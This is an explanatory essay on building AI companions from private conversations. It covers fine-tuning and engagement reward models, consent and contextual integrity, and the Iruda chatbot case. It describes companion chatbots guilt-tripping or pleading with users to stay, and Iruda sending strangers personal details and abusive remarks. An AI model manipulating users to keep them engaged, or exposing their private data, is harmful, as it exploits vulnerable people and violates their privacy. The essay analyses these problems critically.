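# Training AI Companions on Intimate Conversations: Consent, Memorisation and Learned Relational Behaviour

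## How companion models are built from private conversations

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners or confidants. The language model behind one, called a companion model, may come from a company that sells companionship, or it may be a general-purpose model that a user treats as a companion. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, was one of the first companion apps. It gives each user a single customisable character, animated in its own room, and its sign-up survey asks about the user's desires and mental health, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that estimated between 46 and 91 million visits a month from the United Kingdom alone.

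Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from a Reddit forum for users of the chatbot Replika. They found that people were attached to the chatbot much as they would be to a partner or close friend, and shared details of their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences with it. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached than the average user, so the study is better evidence of what people disclose than of how many do so. Some developers build companion models from intimate conversations like these, meaning private exchanges about love, sex, distress or family, between two people or between a person and a chatbot.

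### From a general model to a companion

Developers start with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous quantity of general text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The developer then fine-tunes the model, changing the weights again by training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often dialogue. A description in ordinary prose gives the character a name, some traits and a manner of speaking, and the model processes this description with the conversation so far before each reply. Finally, many developers collect people's reactions to replies and train the model to produce replies more like the ones people liked.

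Meta has published an unusually full account of the process in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The company logs users' conversations, filters them and thins out near-duplicates. Annotators then read a character description, a conversation and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging reply. Meta uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score *r*. Meta models the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give even odds and a lead of two points gives a probability of about 88%.

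Once the reward model is trained, Meta takes real conversations from its logs, generates several new replies to each, and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold. Meta then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing replies and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Smaller networks help to select the fine-tuning examples by predicting from the logs whether a user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

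In this recipe, the user's messages are the context, and the model learns from machine-written replies. When a model is instead fine-tuned on a conversation between two people, one of them supplies the replies, and the model learns to write like that person.

Chai Research, which runs another companion app, used a simpler arrangement in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on novels and other literature. They used users' conversations only to train a reward model, which learned from signs such as whether the user wrote back, asked for a different reply or gave a high star rating. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai could truthfully have said that its chat model had not learned from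 users' conversations, even though those conversations had trained the model that chose its replies.

### Weights, response database and persona file

A conversation can end up in a product's weights, a response database or a persona file, and removing it later is a different task in each case.

A model's weights do not store each conversation separately, as a table stores rows. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, explains that each item's contribution is spread across the weights and that methods for tracing it are still being researched. A developer can retrain the model without the item or filter the model's output. CNIL considers retraining very expensive and delicate, and filtering imperfect, and it allows developers to weigh the cost against the sensitivity of the data.

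Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition of successful removal. A developer has made a model unlearn part of its training data if the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that part. Developers can rarely achieve this exactly with large models, and much of what researchers publish as "unlearning" aims at something weaker, such as making the model refuse certain questions. A paraphrased question or a little further fine-tuning can often bring the suppressed material back. Yoon and colleagues also point out that the influence of deleted examples may survive as a general ability, such as skill at mathematics, even when the model can no longer repeat any of them. A way of comforting or reproaching a partner might likewise persist, although this extrapolates from their argument and they did not test it.

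A response database is a store of written sentences from which a chatbot selects replies instead of composing new ones. Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in 2014, is the best-documented example. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), the database began with pairs of messages and replies from social networks and public forums. After the launch, engineers added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which amounted to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. For each new message, the system retrieved up to 400 candidate replies, ranked them alongside candidates from other generators, and chose one from near the top. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

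A database of this kind can show one person's sentence, word for word, to a stranger. XiaoIce's engineers removed pairs containing personally identifiable information for that sort of reason, but the protection depends on how well the filter works. Deletion is simple in principle, since the operator only has to find the row and erase it. CNIL likewise treats erasure as technically feasible where a system draws on a connected knowledge base. But XiaoIce's engineers also trained a neural network on the same pairs, to answer messages for which the database held no suitable reply, and erasing a row would not have changed that network's weights.

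A persona file is a written profile distilled from someone's messages, which a model reads as instructions without any change to its weights. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that makes such files. The user supplies chat logs, emails or screenshots, a language model extracts habits and manner of speech, and the tool writes them into readable documents, including persona.md. The user can correct the file by typing "he would not say that", or delete it. The tool was designed to preserve departing colleagues' expertise, but it also has a setting for relationships, which Zhou and colleagues say calls for stronger assumptions about consent and local control.

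Such a file need not quote anybody at length. A prompt in *CounterPersona* (2026), a paper on defences against unauthorised profiles, instructs the model to capture a speaker's tone, decision tendencies and contradictions without copying long portions of the dialogue. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, built persona files from 2,500 dialogues by 50 simulated users. The files retained communication style and personality traits as well as facts. Because they gather scattered details in one place, they can expose a person even when the original chats are inaccessible. Real message histories are messier than simulated ones, so the study's exact leakage rates may not apply to them. The person a persona file describes may never learn that it exists. Whoever holds the file can easily erase it, provided they also erase the earlier versions that the tool archives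 at each correction and any copies on other machines.

### Where the conversations come from

Where a conversation comes from is separate from how it enters the product. The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* classifies the ways of collecting training data because each has different implications for developers and for the people whose data they collect. Four sources matter for intimate conversations.

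Scraping is copying content from web pages or apps by program, without asking the people who wrote it. The scraper typically has no dealings with them. In reuse, a company takes conversations it collected for one service and builds another product from them. The writers agreed to something, though perhaps to nothing like a chatbot. With an upload by one party, a participant hands over the whole exchange, including the half that someone else wrote. The last source is the app's own logs of what users say to their companions. These fall under what the OECD calls "provided and observed data", in the extract published by infoDOCKET (2025), a library and information news site.

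People often say loosely that a company "scraped" private chats when any of the four has happened. The word suggests that an outsider took the chats, which implies the wrong remedy in most of these situations. Blocking automated copying does not stop an app from training on its own logs, or a former partner from using an exported message history.

Companies usually get permission to use logs through their terms of service. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese, and finds that they allow companies to use users' content by default to train or improve their systems. Only three platforms let users refuse. One had a settings toggle, another required users to write to the company, and the third offered both. Companies may do less with users' content than their policies allow.

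### Why developers want them

Chai fine-tuned on novels because standard dialogue collections had produced "bland and uninteresting responses". Its users' own chats were much more useful. Irvine and colleagues enlarged the reward model's training set from 62,000 to 24 million logged replies. The gain in average conversation length over a chatbot with no reward model grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, reaching about 50%. Part of the rise came from a change in how much of each conversation the reward model received as input, but the trend had not flattened at the largest size.

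Meta's experiments suggest that the data must also be fresh. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the latest batch it had trained on, but on only 56 to 58% in the three later batches. Guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the newest model raised Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older versions. An app with many users therefore has a supply of recent conversations that a newcomer cannot easily match, and a reason to keep logging them.

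Both companies measured engagement, meaning how long or how often people used the chatbot, but longer conversations are not necessarily better for users. Neither company isolated intimate content, so the experiments show the value of an app's own conversations, whatever their subject. So much of this valuable material is private only because people use companions to talk about love and loneliness.

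### Who can read them

A developer must store conversations in readable form before training a model on them. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review of the app, quotes the app's developer explaining that it cannot offer end-to-end encryption, which lets only the two ends of a conversation read it, because its servers must process the plain text. Encryption between the phone and the server prevents eavesdropping, but the developer can still read the messages.

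The Bureau's June 2026 report on Seewa AI, a companion site that Noé Campo built alone in three weeks, shows how unreliable a promise of privacy can be. The site had nearly 400 users, around 5,000 messages and about $100 a month in recurring revenue. It told users that "All conversations are encrypted" and that what happened between them and their companion stayed there. Both claims were false. Campo could open every conversation and uploaded photograph from his laptop, and he did read the chats. The site had tagged about a third of the photographs as "intimate". "It's scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data," Campo told the Bureau, adding that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible.

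Campo had also built a system that emailed users after several days of silence, drawing on their last conversation. One sample email asked whether the user's boss was still annoying them. The Bureau does not report that he trained a model on the chats, but a developer who can read every chat can also copy them, sell them or train on them, and the users have no way to tell.

### Consent, memorisation and behavioural contamination

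Any companion model built from private conversations raises the question of whether everyone in those conversations agreed to this use. A ticked consent box does not settle it. Zhan and colleagues observe that users of romantic apps consent at registration, before any attachment has formed, and disclose more as the attachment deepens; opting out later usually protects only future chats. Contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, offers another way to judge such cases.

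A model can also memorise particular training text, so that someone can reproduce the text from the model or infer that it was in the training set. Meta runs automated checks for names and other high-risk identifiers before it uses its logs for annotation or training. A conversation can still identify someone without naming them if it mentions an illness, a workplace and an affair that together would let friends recognise the person.

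Relational behaviour is a way of acting towards a conversation partner. Some of it is unwelcome, such as guilt-tripping, which makes someone feel responsible for another's hurt in order to change what they do, or clinginess, which means repeatedly demanding contact or reassurance and resisting the other person's leaving. Behavioural contamination occurs when a model picks up such habits from its training conversations. It could happen even if everyone consented and the model memorised no sentences. It is also hard to establish, because a chatbot that pleads with its user to stay might have learned to do so from couples who pleaded with each other, or from engagement optimisation, the training or design of a chatbot to keep people talking. The transcript would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires comparing models that differ only in the conversations they learned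 from.

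## Contextual integrity as a test for reusing a conversation

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) set out to explain why surveillance can wrong people even in public places, which existing theories of privacy had not explained satisfactorily. She argued that every social setting has norms about what personal information people may reveal there and norms about where that information may go next. For example, a patient may describe symptoms to a doctor, who may discuss them with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

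Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) develops this into a general account, in which people have privacy when information about them flows as the norms of the setting lead them to expect. Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself or to keep others from having it. People lose no privacy by telling a good friend about a troubled marriage, but they are angry when the friend repeats it.

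### The five parameters

An analyst describes a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Transmission principles include confidentiality, reciprocity, sale, legal compulsion and the subject's consent. The analyst identifies people by their roles, such as doctor or friend, because the same fact may properly reach someone in one role but not in another.

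Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that an account which omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. For example, defenders of street cameras omit the transmission principle when they point out that any passer-by could see the same people. People in a street can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through a camera, so the cameras change the principle from reciprocal to one-way observation.

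The test has two stages. In the first, the analyst compares the new flow with the established norms of the setting. If the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle depart from those norms, the flow is a prima facie violation, which a good enough reason may still excuse. In the second, the analyst considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as autonomy and fairness, and then the purposes of the setting.

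Nissenbaum usually illustrates the second stage with an example from medicine. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, and she accepts this departure from strict confidentiality because it serves the purposes of healthcare. Passing records to employers would undermine those purposes, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, putting their own and other people's health at risk.

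### A late-night message

Suppose Ines cannot sleep and texts her partner Daniel at one in the morning. She tells him that her father is drinking again and that she is frightened of losing everyone, and she asks him not to give up on her. Daniel doesn't know what to reply, so he pastes the message, without her name, into a post on an advice forum. Months later, a company scrapes the forum to train a companion model.

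| Parameter | Text to Daniel | Post on the forum | Scrape for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ines, confiding in her partner | Daniel, seeking advice | The forum's website |
| Recipient | Daniel, as her partner | Forum members and anyone who opens the page | The companion's developer |
| Subject | Ines and her father | Ines, her father and Daniel | The same three people |
| Type of information | Fear and family trouble | The same, as part of a relationship problem | The same, as a sample of how partners talk |
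| Transmission principle | In confidence | Openly, in the hope of advice, without Ines's knowledge | By automated copying, for profit, without asking Ines or Daniel |

Daniel's post changes the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, and it makes him one of the subjects. Not all of these changes break a norm. Most people would accept his asking a close friend for advice, and he might tell the friend nearly everything in the post. But the friend would owe Ines some discretion, which the forum's readers do not. Leaving out her name hides her identity from strangers, but her sister might still recognise her. In Daniel's defence, he needs help, and getting it may be good for the relationship. His defence would be stronger if he had paraphrased the message.

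When the company scrapes the post, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle change again, while the subjects and the words stay the same. Forum members at least read the message to help, whereas the company collects it as an example of intimate talk. A scraper might also ignore a notice forbidding the copying. Lee and Hong (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text from the web. They found that owners signal their wishes in many ways, including copyright notices, watermarks and terms of service, and that the people who collect AI training data do not entirely respect them. Even a scraper that obeyed every such signal would be following the wishes of Daniel or the forum, not those of Ines, who never had a chance to post a notice.

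The scrape is also much harder to excuse at the second stage. The developer benefits and future users may get a warmer companion, but Ines gets nothing and risks exposure. Partners confide in each other partly because they expect their words to stay private. If companies routinely trained on such messages, people would have a reason to hold back when they most needed to speak. A better companion for strangers does not offset that harm to intimate relationships, and developers have other material, such as the novels Chai used to fine-tune its model.

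### The other person in the conversation

Suppose the company asks Daniel for permission and he gives it. He can agree to the use of his own account of the relationship, but not on behalf of Ines. When consent is the transmission principle, it is usually the consent of the information's subject, and having Ines's message does not make Daniel its only subject. The two-party problem is that one person's consent cannot cover what the other wrote. It arises whenever one participant uploads a whole exchange, as with Iruda, a chatbot made from couples' messages, and with replicas of former partners.

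Deleting everything a person wrote does not necessarily remove their private information from a training set. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply about custody of her children still reveals the divorce. Even if the developer removes the whole conversation, the training set may include another in which Bob tells Charlie about the divorce.

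Researchers call this interdependent privacy. An early large-scale example was Facebook's Applications feature, which passed information about a user's friends to third parties almost invisibly, according to *Contextual gaps*. People have made the same complaint about AI products that connect to message archives. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that the strongest public objection to one such product was that users' conversation partners had never agreed. For that paper, they built an imitation of one author from ten years of personal messages.

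A language model would need to identify the other people in a conversation before a developer could rely on it to find and remove their secrets. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. It adds "secondary subjects", the additional people whom the shared data exposes, to the five parameters, and uses 97 short scenarios involving things like group chats and contact lists. Six of the eight open models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so a model that tended to agree would have done well. Seven of the eight scored below 74% at identifying the secondary subjects. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind the best current ones, so these scores probably understate what a developer could now achieve.

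Asking everyone for consent would not work either. Ines's father did not agree to her telling Daniel about his drinking, and a rule requiring his agreement would forbid people to talk to their partners about their families. Under contextual integrity, Ines did nothing wrong, because partners may confide in each other about relatives. That norm does not allow a company to take the message for training.

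### Consent forms and public posts

Most apps rely on notice-and-consent, in which the company publishes its terms and may do whatever they describe once the user accepts them. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies cannot fix this model, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. Someone signing up to a companion app would have to foresee what a model trained on their future chats might reveal. Brown and colleagues doubt that anyone can give informed consent to such training while researchers are still working out how to measure the risks.

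Consent still matters in Nissenbaum's theory, as one transmission principle among many. But a company cannot make an information flow appropriate just by following a procedure. It also has to consider what the information is, who receives it and what the setting is for. Notice-and-consent is also weak for conversations because it deals only with the person who signs up. Daniel accepted the forum's terms, but Ines may not know the forum exists.

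Nissenbaum argues that "public" is not synonymous with "up for grabs", so dividing information into private and public does not settle whether it may be reused. Daniel made the message public when he posted it, but that alone does not entitle anyone to copy it. In her example, ten shoppers each glimpse the contents of a trolley, while one company records the contents on all ten occasions and ends up with a record that none of the shoppers could have compiled. Brown and colleagues add that people sometimes publish text precisely to violate someone's privacy, so its being publicly readable is poor evidence that its subject wanted it read.

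### What a model would have to do to preserve privacy

Brown and colleagues argue that, to preserve privacy, a language model must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. To build such a model, a developer would need to know which information is secret, who already knows it and where they may discuss it. Two partners may share a secret, but so may a large group, such as the more than 300 journalists who worked on the leaked financial documents known as the Panama Papers. Developers therefore cannot assume that information is harmless just because many people have repeated it.

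The two usual technical protections do much less than this. One is sanitisation, in which software removes private details from the text before training. It works for card numbers and other details with a fixed format, but badly for a question about custody, which is revealing only to a reader who can infer the divorce.

The other is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training algorithm *A* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models, Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. It is hard to decide what counts as a record. If four people quote Ines's message in their replies to Daniel, her secret is in five posts. If each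 post is a separate record, adding or removing all five can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, so the guarantee protects her very little.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This rule would exclude Ines's message and most of the data that makes companion models effective. Part of their argument is out of date, because they wrote in 2022 that models were poor at understanding context, and models have since become much better at it. But even a better model cannot take account of facts it does not have. Ines may have asked Daniel over breakfast never to mention her father's drinking, and nothing in the text would show it.

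### Custom, disagreement and the missing recipient

A test that starts from existing norms may protect bad ones. Zhan and colleagues found default permission to train in romantic AI platforms' terms. If users come to expect this, the first stage of the test will find no breach. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that once posting photographs online is normal, the practice cannot violate contextual integrity, even when new software can turn the photographs into fake pornography. A defender could answer that making the fake is a new flow of information, which breaks the norms under which people shared the photograph. Training on chats by default is a harder case, because the practice itself may become the norm. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) predicts a similar problem if courts adopted the theory. Companies would modify practices that lost in court and try again,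 while practices that survived would gradually become part of the customs judges used to assess later cases.

Nissenbaum accepts that her test is conservative. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they often reflect a settled compromise between competing interests, though she grants that critics may find this naive and that some customs exist because they suit the powerful. Her reply rests on the test's second stage, so it is a good one only if someone carries that stage out. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) summarises the criterion: norms are legitimate insofar as they support, rather than undermine, the purposes and values of their setting. Training on confidences could therefore fail the test, however common it became, if it made people afraid to confide. By 2019 Nissenbaum had also concluded that an analyst can assess a practice this way without first finding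 an older one to compare it with.

People may also disagree about which norms apply. Diamantis imagines a neutral judge deciding a case about web searches. Nissenbaum compares people who search the web to library users, whose reading librarians keep confidential. Google could reply that people who search the web are its customers, or even the product it sells to advertisers. The owner of a companion app could likewise call it entertainment while a user calls it a friendship, and different norms would follow. In *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, Prégent (2025) objects to the library comparison itself. She argues that if norms get their authority from the setting that shaped them, an analyst cannot apply them to another. She concludes that when a technology upends a setting's norms and values, the test can judge it only in retrospect.

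These objections are strongest when the test is applied to chats between a person and an AI companion, because such relationships are too new to have many settled norms. They are much weaker for the reuse of messages between two people. Couples confided in each other long before chatbots existed, and few people would dispute that Ines wrote to Daniel in confidence. Diamantis also does not claim that rival theories would do better, and he allows that they may all be worse.

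The five parameters also fit a letter better than they fit a model, which has no single recipient. One way to handle this is to treat training and later use of the model as separate flows. In the first, the developer receives Ines's message, and in the second, anyone who uses the companion is a possible recipient if it can output her words. Brown and colleagues argue similarly that training a model for public use on text not meant to be that public violates the original expectations of privacy.

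Contextual integrity is harder to apply to the app's own logs. When the company trains on a message that a user sent so that the companion could reply, the sender, recipient, subject and type of information stay the same, and only the use changes. An analyst can write the permitted use into the transmission principle, but the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by buying the company that holds it. The question is still open. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for AI agents, which may act in many settings at once.

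Contextual integrity is a theory of information flows, so the test does not cover behavioural contamination. If a companion learned from Ines and thousands of others to beg people not to give up on it, the developer may have wronged her by taking her message, but the begging itself would not expose her. Whether a companion should plead with its users is a separate ethical question.

### Do machine-learning papers apply the theory?

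Contextual integrity has become popular among researchers who test language models, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* that these researchers misuse it. The paper examines nine works that use the theory. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but eight replaced the idea of appropriate flow with something narrower, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of a statute. All nine used a stand-in for social norms, usually laws or people's stated preferences, and none carried out the second stage.

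Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that neither stand-in, legality or people's preferences, is good enough. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves the purposes of healthcare. The point about preferences matters for companion apps because their owners could easily survey their users. Even if most users said they did not mind the company training on their chats, the survey would not show whether the partners and parents they describe minded.

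Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) side with the critics in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what people type into chatbots and found that over three quarters proposed a method meant for every kind of use. They call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for such tools, but recommend it for working out what a particular application needs. They respond to the argument that an imperfect general tool is better than none by saying that it may give people a false sense of security and lead them to disclose more.

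Other researchers have kept using the theory, sometimes while acknowledging the problem. *Need to Know* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a user's request before sending it to a remote model. The system sorts sensitive details into those the task requires and those it does not, and the paper concedes that this simplifies norms that depend on roles and purposes. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores AI agents by whether they share what a situation calls for and withhold the rest. Hussain and colleagues did address one of the critics' complaints, that researchers rarely check whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. They worded each question in five ways and found that answers to questions about other people's privacy still depended heavily on the phrasing. But they wrote every scenario as a violation, so a model could get a perfect score by always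 answering that sharing would be inappropriate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the nine works, but they want researchers who are measuring data minimisation, the practice of sharing no more than a task requires, to say so. The distinction would matter to Ines because a filter that minimises data could delete the references to her father and keep her plea. The developer could then report that it had removed the sensitive details, even if nobody had considered whether the message belonged in the training set.

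## Iruda: a chatbot made from couples' messages

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released a chatbot called Iruda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The character, often called Lee Luda in English-language reports, was a 20-year-old student who wanted to be everybody's friend. According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021, after complaints about its insults to minorities. By then people had also learned that its lines came from private messages, many of them between couples. A regulator has since penalised the company and a court has ruled against it, and these decisions make Iruda one of the best-documented cases of the two-party problem.

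### How Scatter Lab got the messages

Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, which analysed people's conversations for signs of affection. The conversations came from KakaoTalk, a messaging app that about 90% of South Koreans use. Someone who wondered whether a partner or a date liked them could export their chat as a file, upload it to Science of Love and pay about $4.50 for a report. The app analysed details such as how quickly each person replied, who tended to text first, and which phrases and emojis they used. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Science of Love had 2.3 million downloads in South Korea.

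An exported chat contains both people's messages. The person whose feelings were in question probably didn't know about the upload. The user could hardly ask their permission without revealing the doubt that had led them to the app.

Scatter Lab was open with other developers about the collection. It advertised that it had 10 billion KakaoTalk messages to power its AI and repeated the figure in conference talks. But Kim reports that the app's users did not know the company was using their messages to develop AI services.

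### One collection, two uses

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated how Scatter Lab had used the chats. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English account of the decision, describes two separate uses between February 2020 and January 2021.

The company trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, an average of more than 15,000 sentences per user, which is enough to cover months or years of a relationship. It did not delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in those sentences. The 600,000 figure counts only the apps' users, and each of them had been talking to somebody, so the training data probably included the words of many more people.

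Scatter Lab also built a database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties, and programmed Iruda to answer by choosing one of them. The model chose using what it had learned in training about how Korean conversations go. Restricting the database to young women presumably helped Iruda sound like one person, although thousands of people had written her lines. XiaoIce had worked in much the same way, but Iruda's sentences came from private messages.

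It is unclear how many of these women had installed either app, because the published accounts of the decision do not separate female users' own messages from those uploaded by their partners. If a man uploaded his chats with his girlfriend, her messages would have been as suitable for the database as a female user's own.

### Names, addresses and account numbers

Users soon noticed that Iruda's replies sometimes contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. Iruda chose its replies from a database of sentences that people had really typed, so it could send someone's address to a stranger without having memorised it. A model that composes its own sentences can also reveal private details, by memorising them during training and repeating them. An account in the AI Incident Database says the details in Iruda's replies "probably" came from conversations submitted to the apps, and given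 how the system worked, it is hard to see where else they could have come from.

*AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* (Koo, 15 January 2021) reports that Scatter Lab denied there was any danger. The company said it had de-identified the database and split it into independent sentences. It also said the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored them as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so no personal information could leak.

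Splitting up a conversation protects people to some extent. "I told you he can't find out" means little to someone who has not read the messages around it. But a person who texts her address or account number normally puts all of it in one message, so the details that most need protection stay intact. The argument about vectors is mistaken, because a network that stores everything as numbers can still reproduce passages of its training text. The commission also found that the company had taken no measures to clean the training data, contrary to the claim that it had.

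Scatter Lab may well have filtered the database, as it said, and still missed many personal details. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 contained a phone number or an address, and the filter removed 99% of these. A database of 100 million sentences would start with 10,000 such details and still contain 100 after filtering. With hundreds of thousands of people chatting to Iruda every week, somebody would probably see one.

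### Abusive replies

Iruda also made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and sexual comments to some users. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* that by 10 January a growing number of people online were demanding its suspension.

Scatter Lab said that this behaviour came from the original data, not from anyone who had talked to Iruda since the launch. This is believable, partly because it would have suited the company to blame the users, some of whom had set out to provoke the chatbot, and partly because the explanation fits Iruda's design. Users could choose the subject and keep pushing, but they could not make Iruda produce a sentence that was missing from its database.

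However, the people who wrote the sentences were not necessarily prejudiced. If a user asked Iruda about gay people, it might select "Ugh, I can't stand them", which one friend had sent another about wasps. The reply would be homophobic, although the original message was not, because Iruda had matched that sentence to that question. A reply containing a slur is different, because somebody must have typed the slur.

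Screenshots cannot show how many of the offensive replies were of each kind, or how common such replies were, since people share the worst replies they get and not the ordinary ones. To find out, someone would have had to trace each reply to its original conversation. Scatter Lab was best placed to do this, but it had stored the sentences separately and was about to destroy the database. The data supplied the words and users' prompting helped to determine which ones appeared, but nobody has measured how much of the abuse came from prejudice in the messages and how much from bad matching.

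Iruda is weaker evidence of behavioural contamination than it may seem, because it talked like the people in its data largely by repeating their messages. An engineer could have removed an unwanted line by deleting its row from the data. That would not have worked on a model that had learned to sulk or plead from the same chats and composed its own sentences. The chats were also an unusual sample, since people uploaded them when they were unsure of someone's affection.

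### The sample on GitHub

Reporters and users soon found that Scatter Lab had published real KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages were among the files of AI models that the company had shared there from October 2019 to January 2021. The commission counted 1,431 sentences. According to *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석* (Park, 2021), a commentary in a Korean law journal, these sentences contained 22 given names and 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods, and revealed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

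Scatter Lab described the file slightly differently, saying it held 100 conversations, or roughly 1,700 sentences, which staff had extracted for internal tests. The company admitted that the software that automatically removed real names had missed some, in a statement reported by Cho in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*.

The file held a tiny fraction of the collection, but it was in some ways more revealing than the database. Iruda's users saw one sentence at a time, whereas anyone who opened the file could read consecutive messages from the same chat. A given name, a neighbourhood and a quarrel could be enough for a colleague or a former partner to recognise someone. The company made the page private, but this did not remove any copies that people had already downloaded.

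### What the company offered to delete

Scatter Lab issued its first formal apology late on 13 January 2021. The company apologised for the GitHub file, but maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent it had obtained, and offered to delete data only for users who asked. Many users wanted it to destroy all the KakaoTalk data. A group of civic organisations called the affair a disaster and urged the government to make clear and specific rules.

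Koo reports that two days later the company went further and promised to destroy the whole response database and the conversation model as soon as the authorities had finished investigating. The promise was voluntary and came more than three months before the commission's decision, so it was not a response to a model deletion order, in which a regulator or court makes a company destroy a model because of the data used to build it.

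Scatter Lab said it would not use the original chats in future conversation models, but it would delete them only at a user's request. So although it would destroy what it had made from the messages, it would keep the messages and could have used them to make the same things again. A partner who had never used the app was in the worst position, with no account and no reason to suspect that there was anything to delete.

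### The commission's decision

On 28 April 2021, the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Of this, 55.5 million won was a surcharge and 47.8 million was a fine. It was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. The eight violations, which Jo describes in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, fall into three groups.

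| Where | Violations |
|---|---|
| Science of Love and Text At | Failing to inform people clearly and obtain their consent; collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent; processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent; keeping the data of people who had left; failing to destroy or set apart the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Iruda | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent; using KakaoTalk messages for training and operation beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
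| GitHub | Giving the public pseudonymised data that included details usable to identify someone |

None of the three services had an age limit. According to Yonhap, the commission estimated that the violations affected 120,000 children under 14 through Science of Love, 48,000 through Text At and 39,000 through Iruda.

Scatter Lab's main defence was that users had agreed. The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" as a possible use of their data, and the company treated logging in as acceptance. The commission rejected this defence. According to Park's summary, it reasoned that logging in to have a chat analysed did not count as agreeing to a new service that might show users' words to others. Users could not have foreseen anything like Iruda from the phrase "new service development". Using their messages anyway restricted their right to decide what happened to their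 own information and exposed them to harm they could not have predicted.

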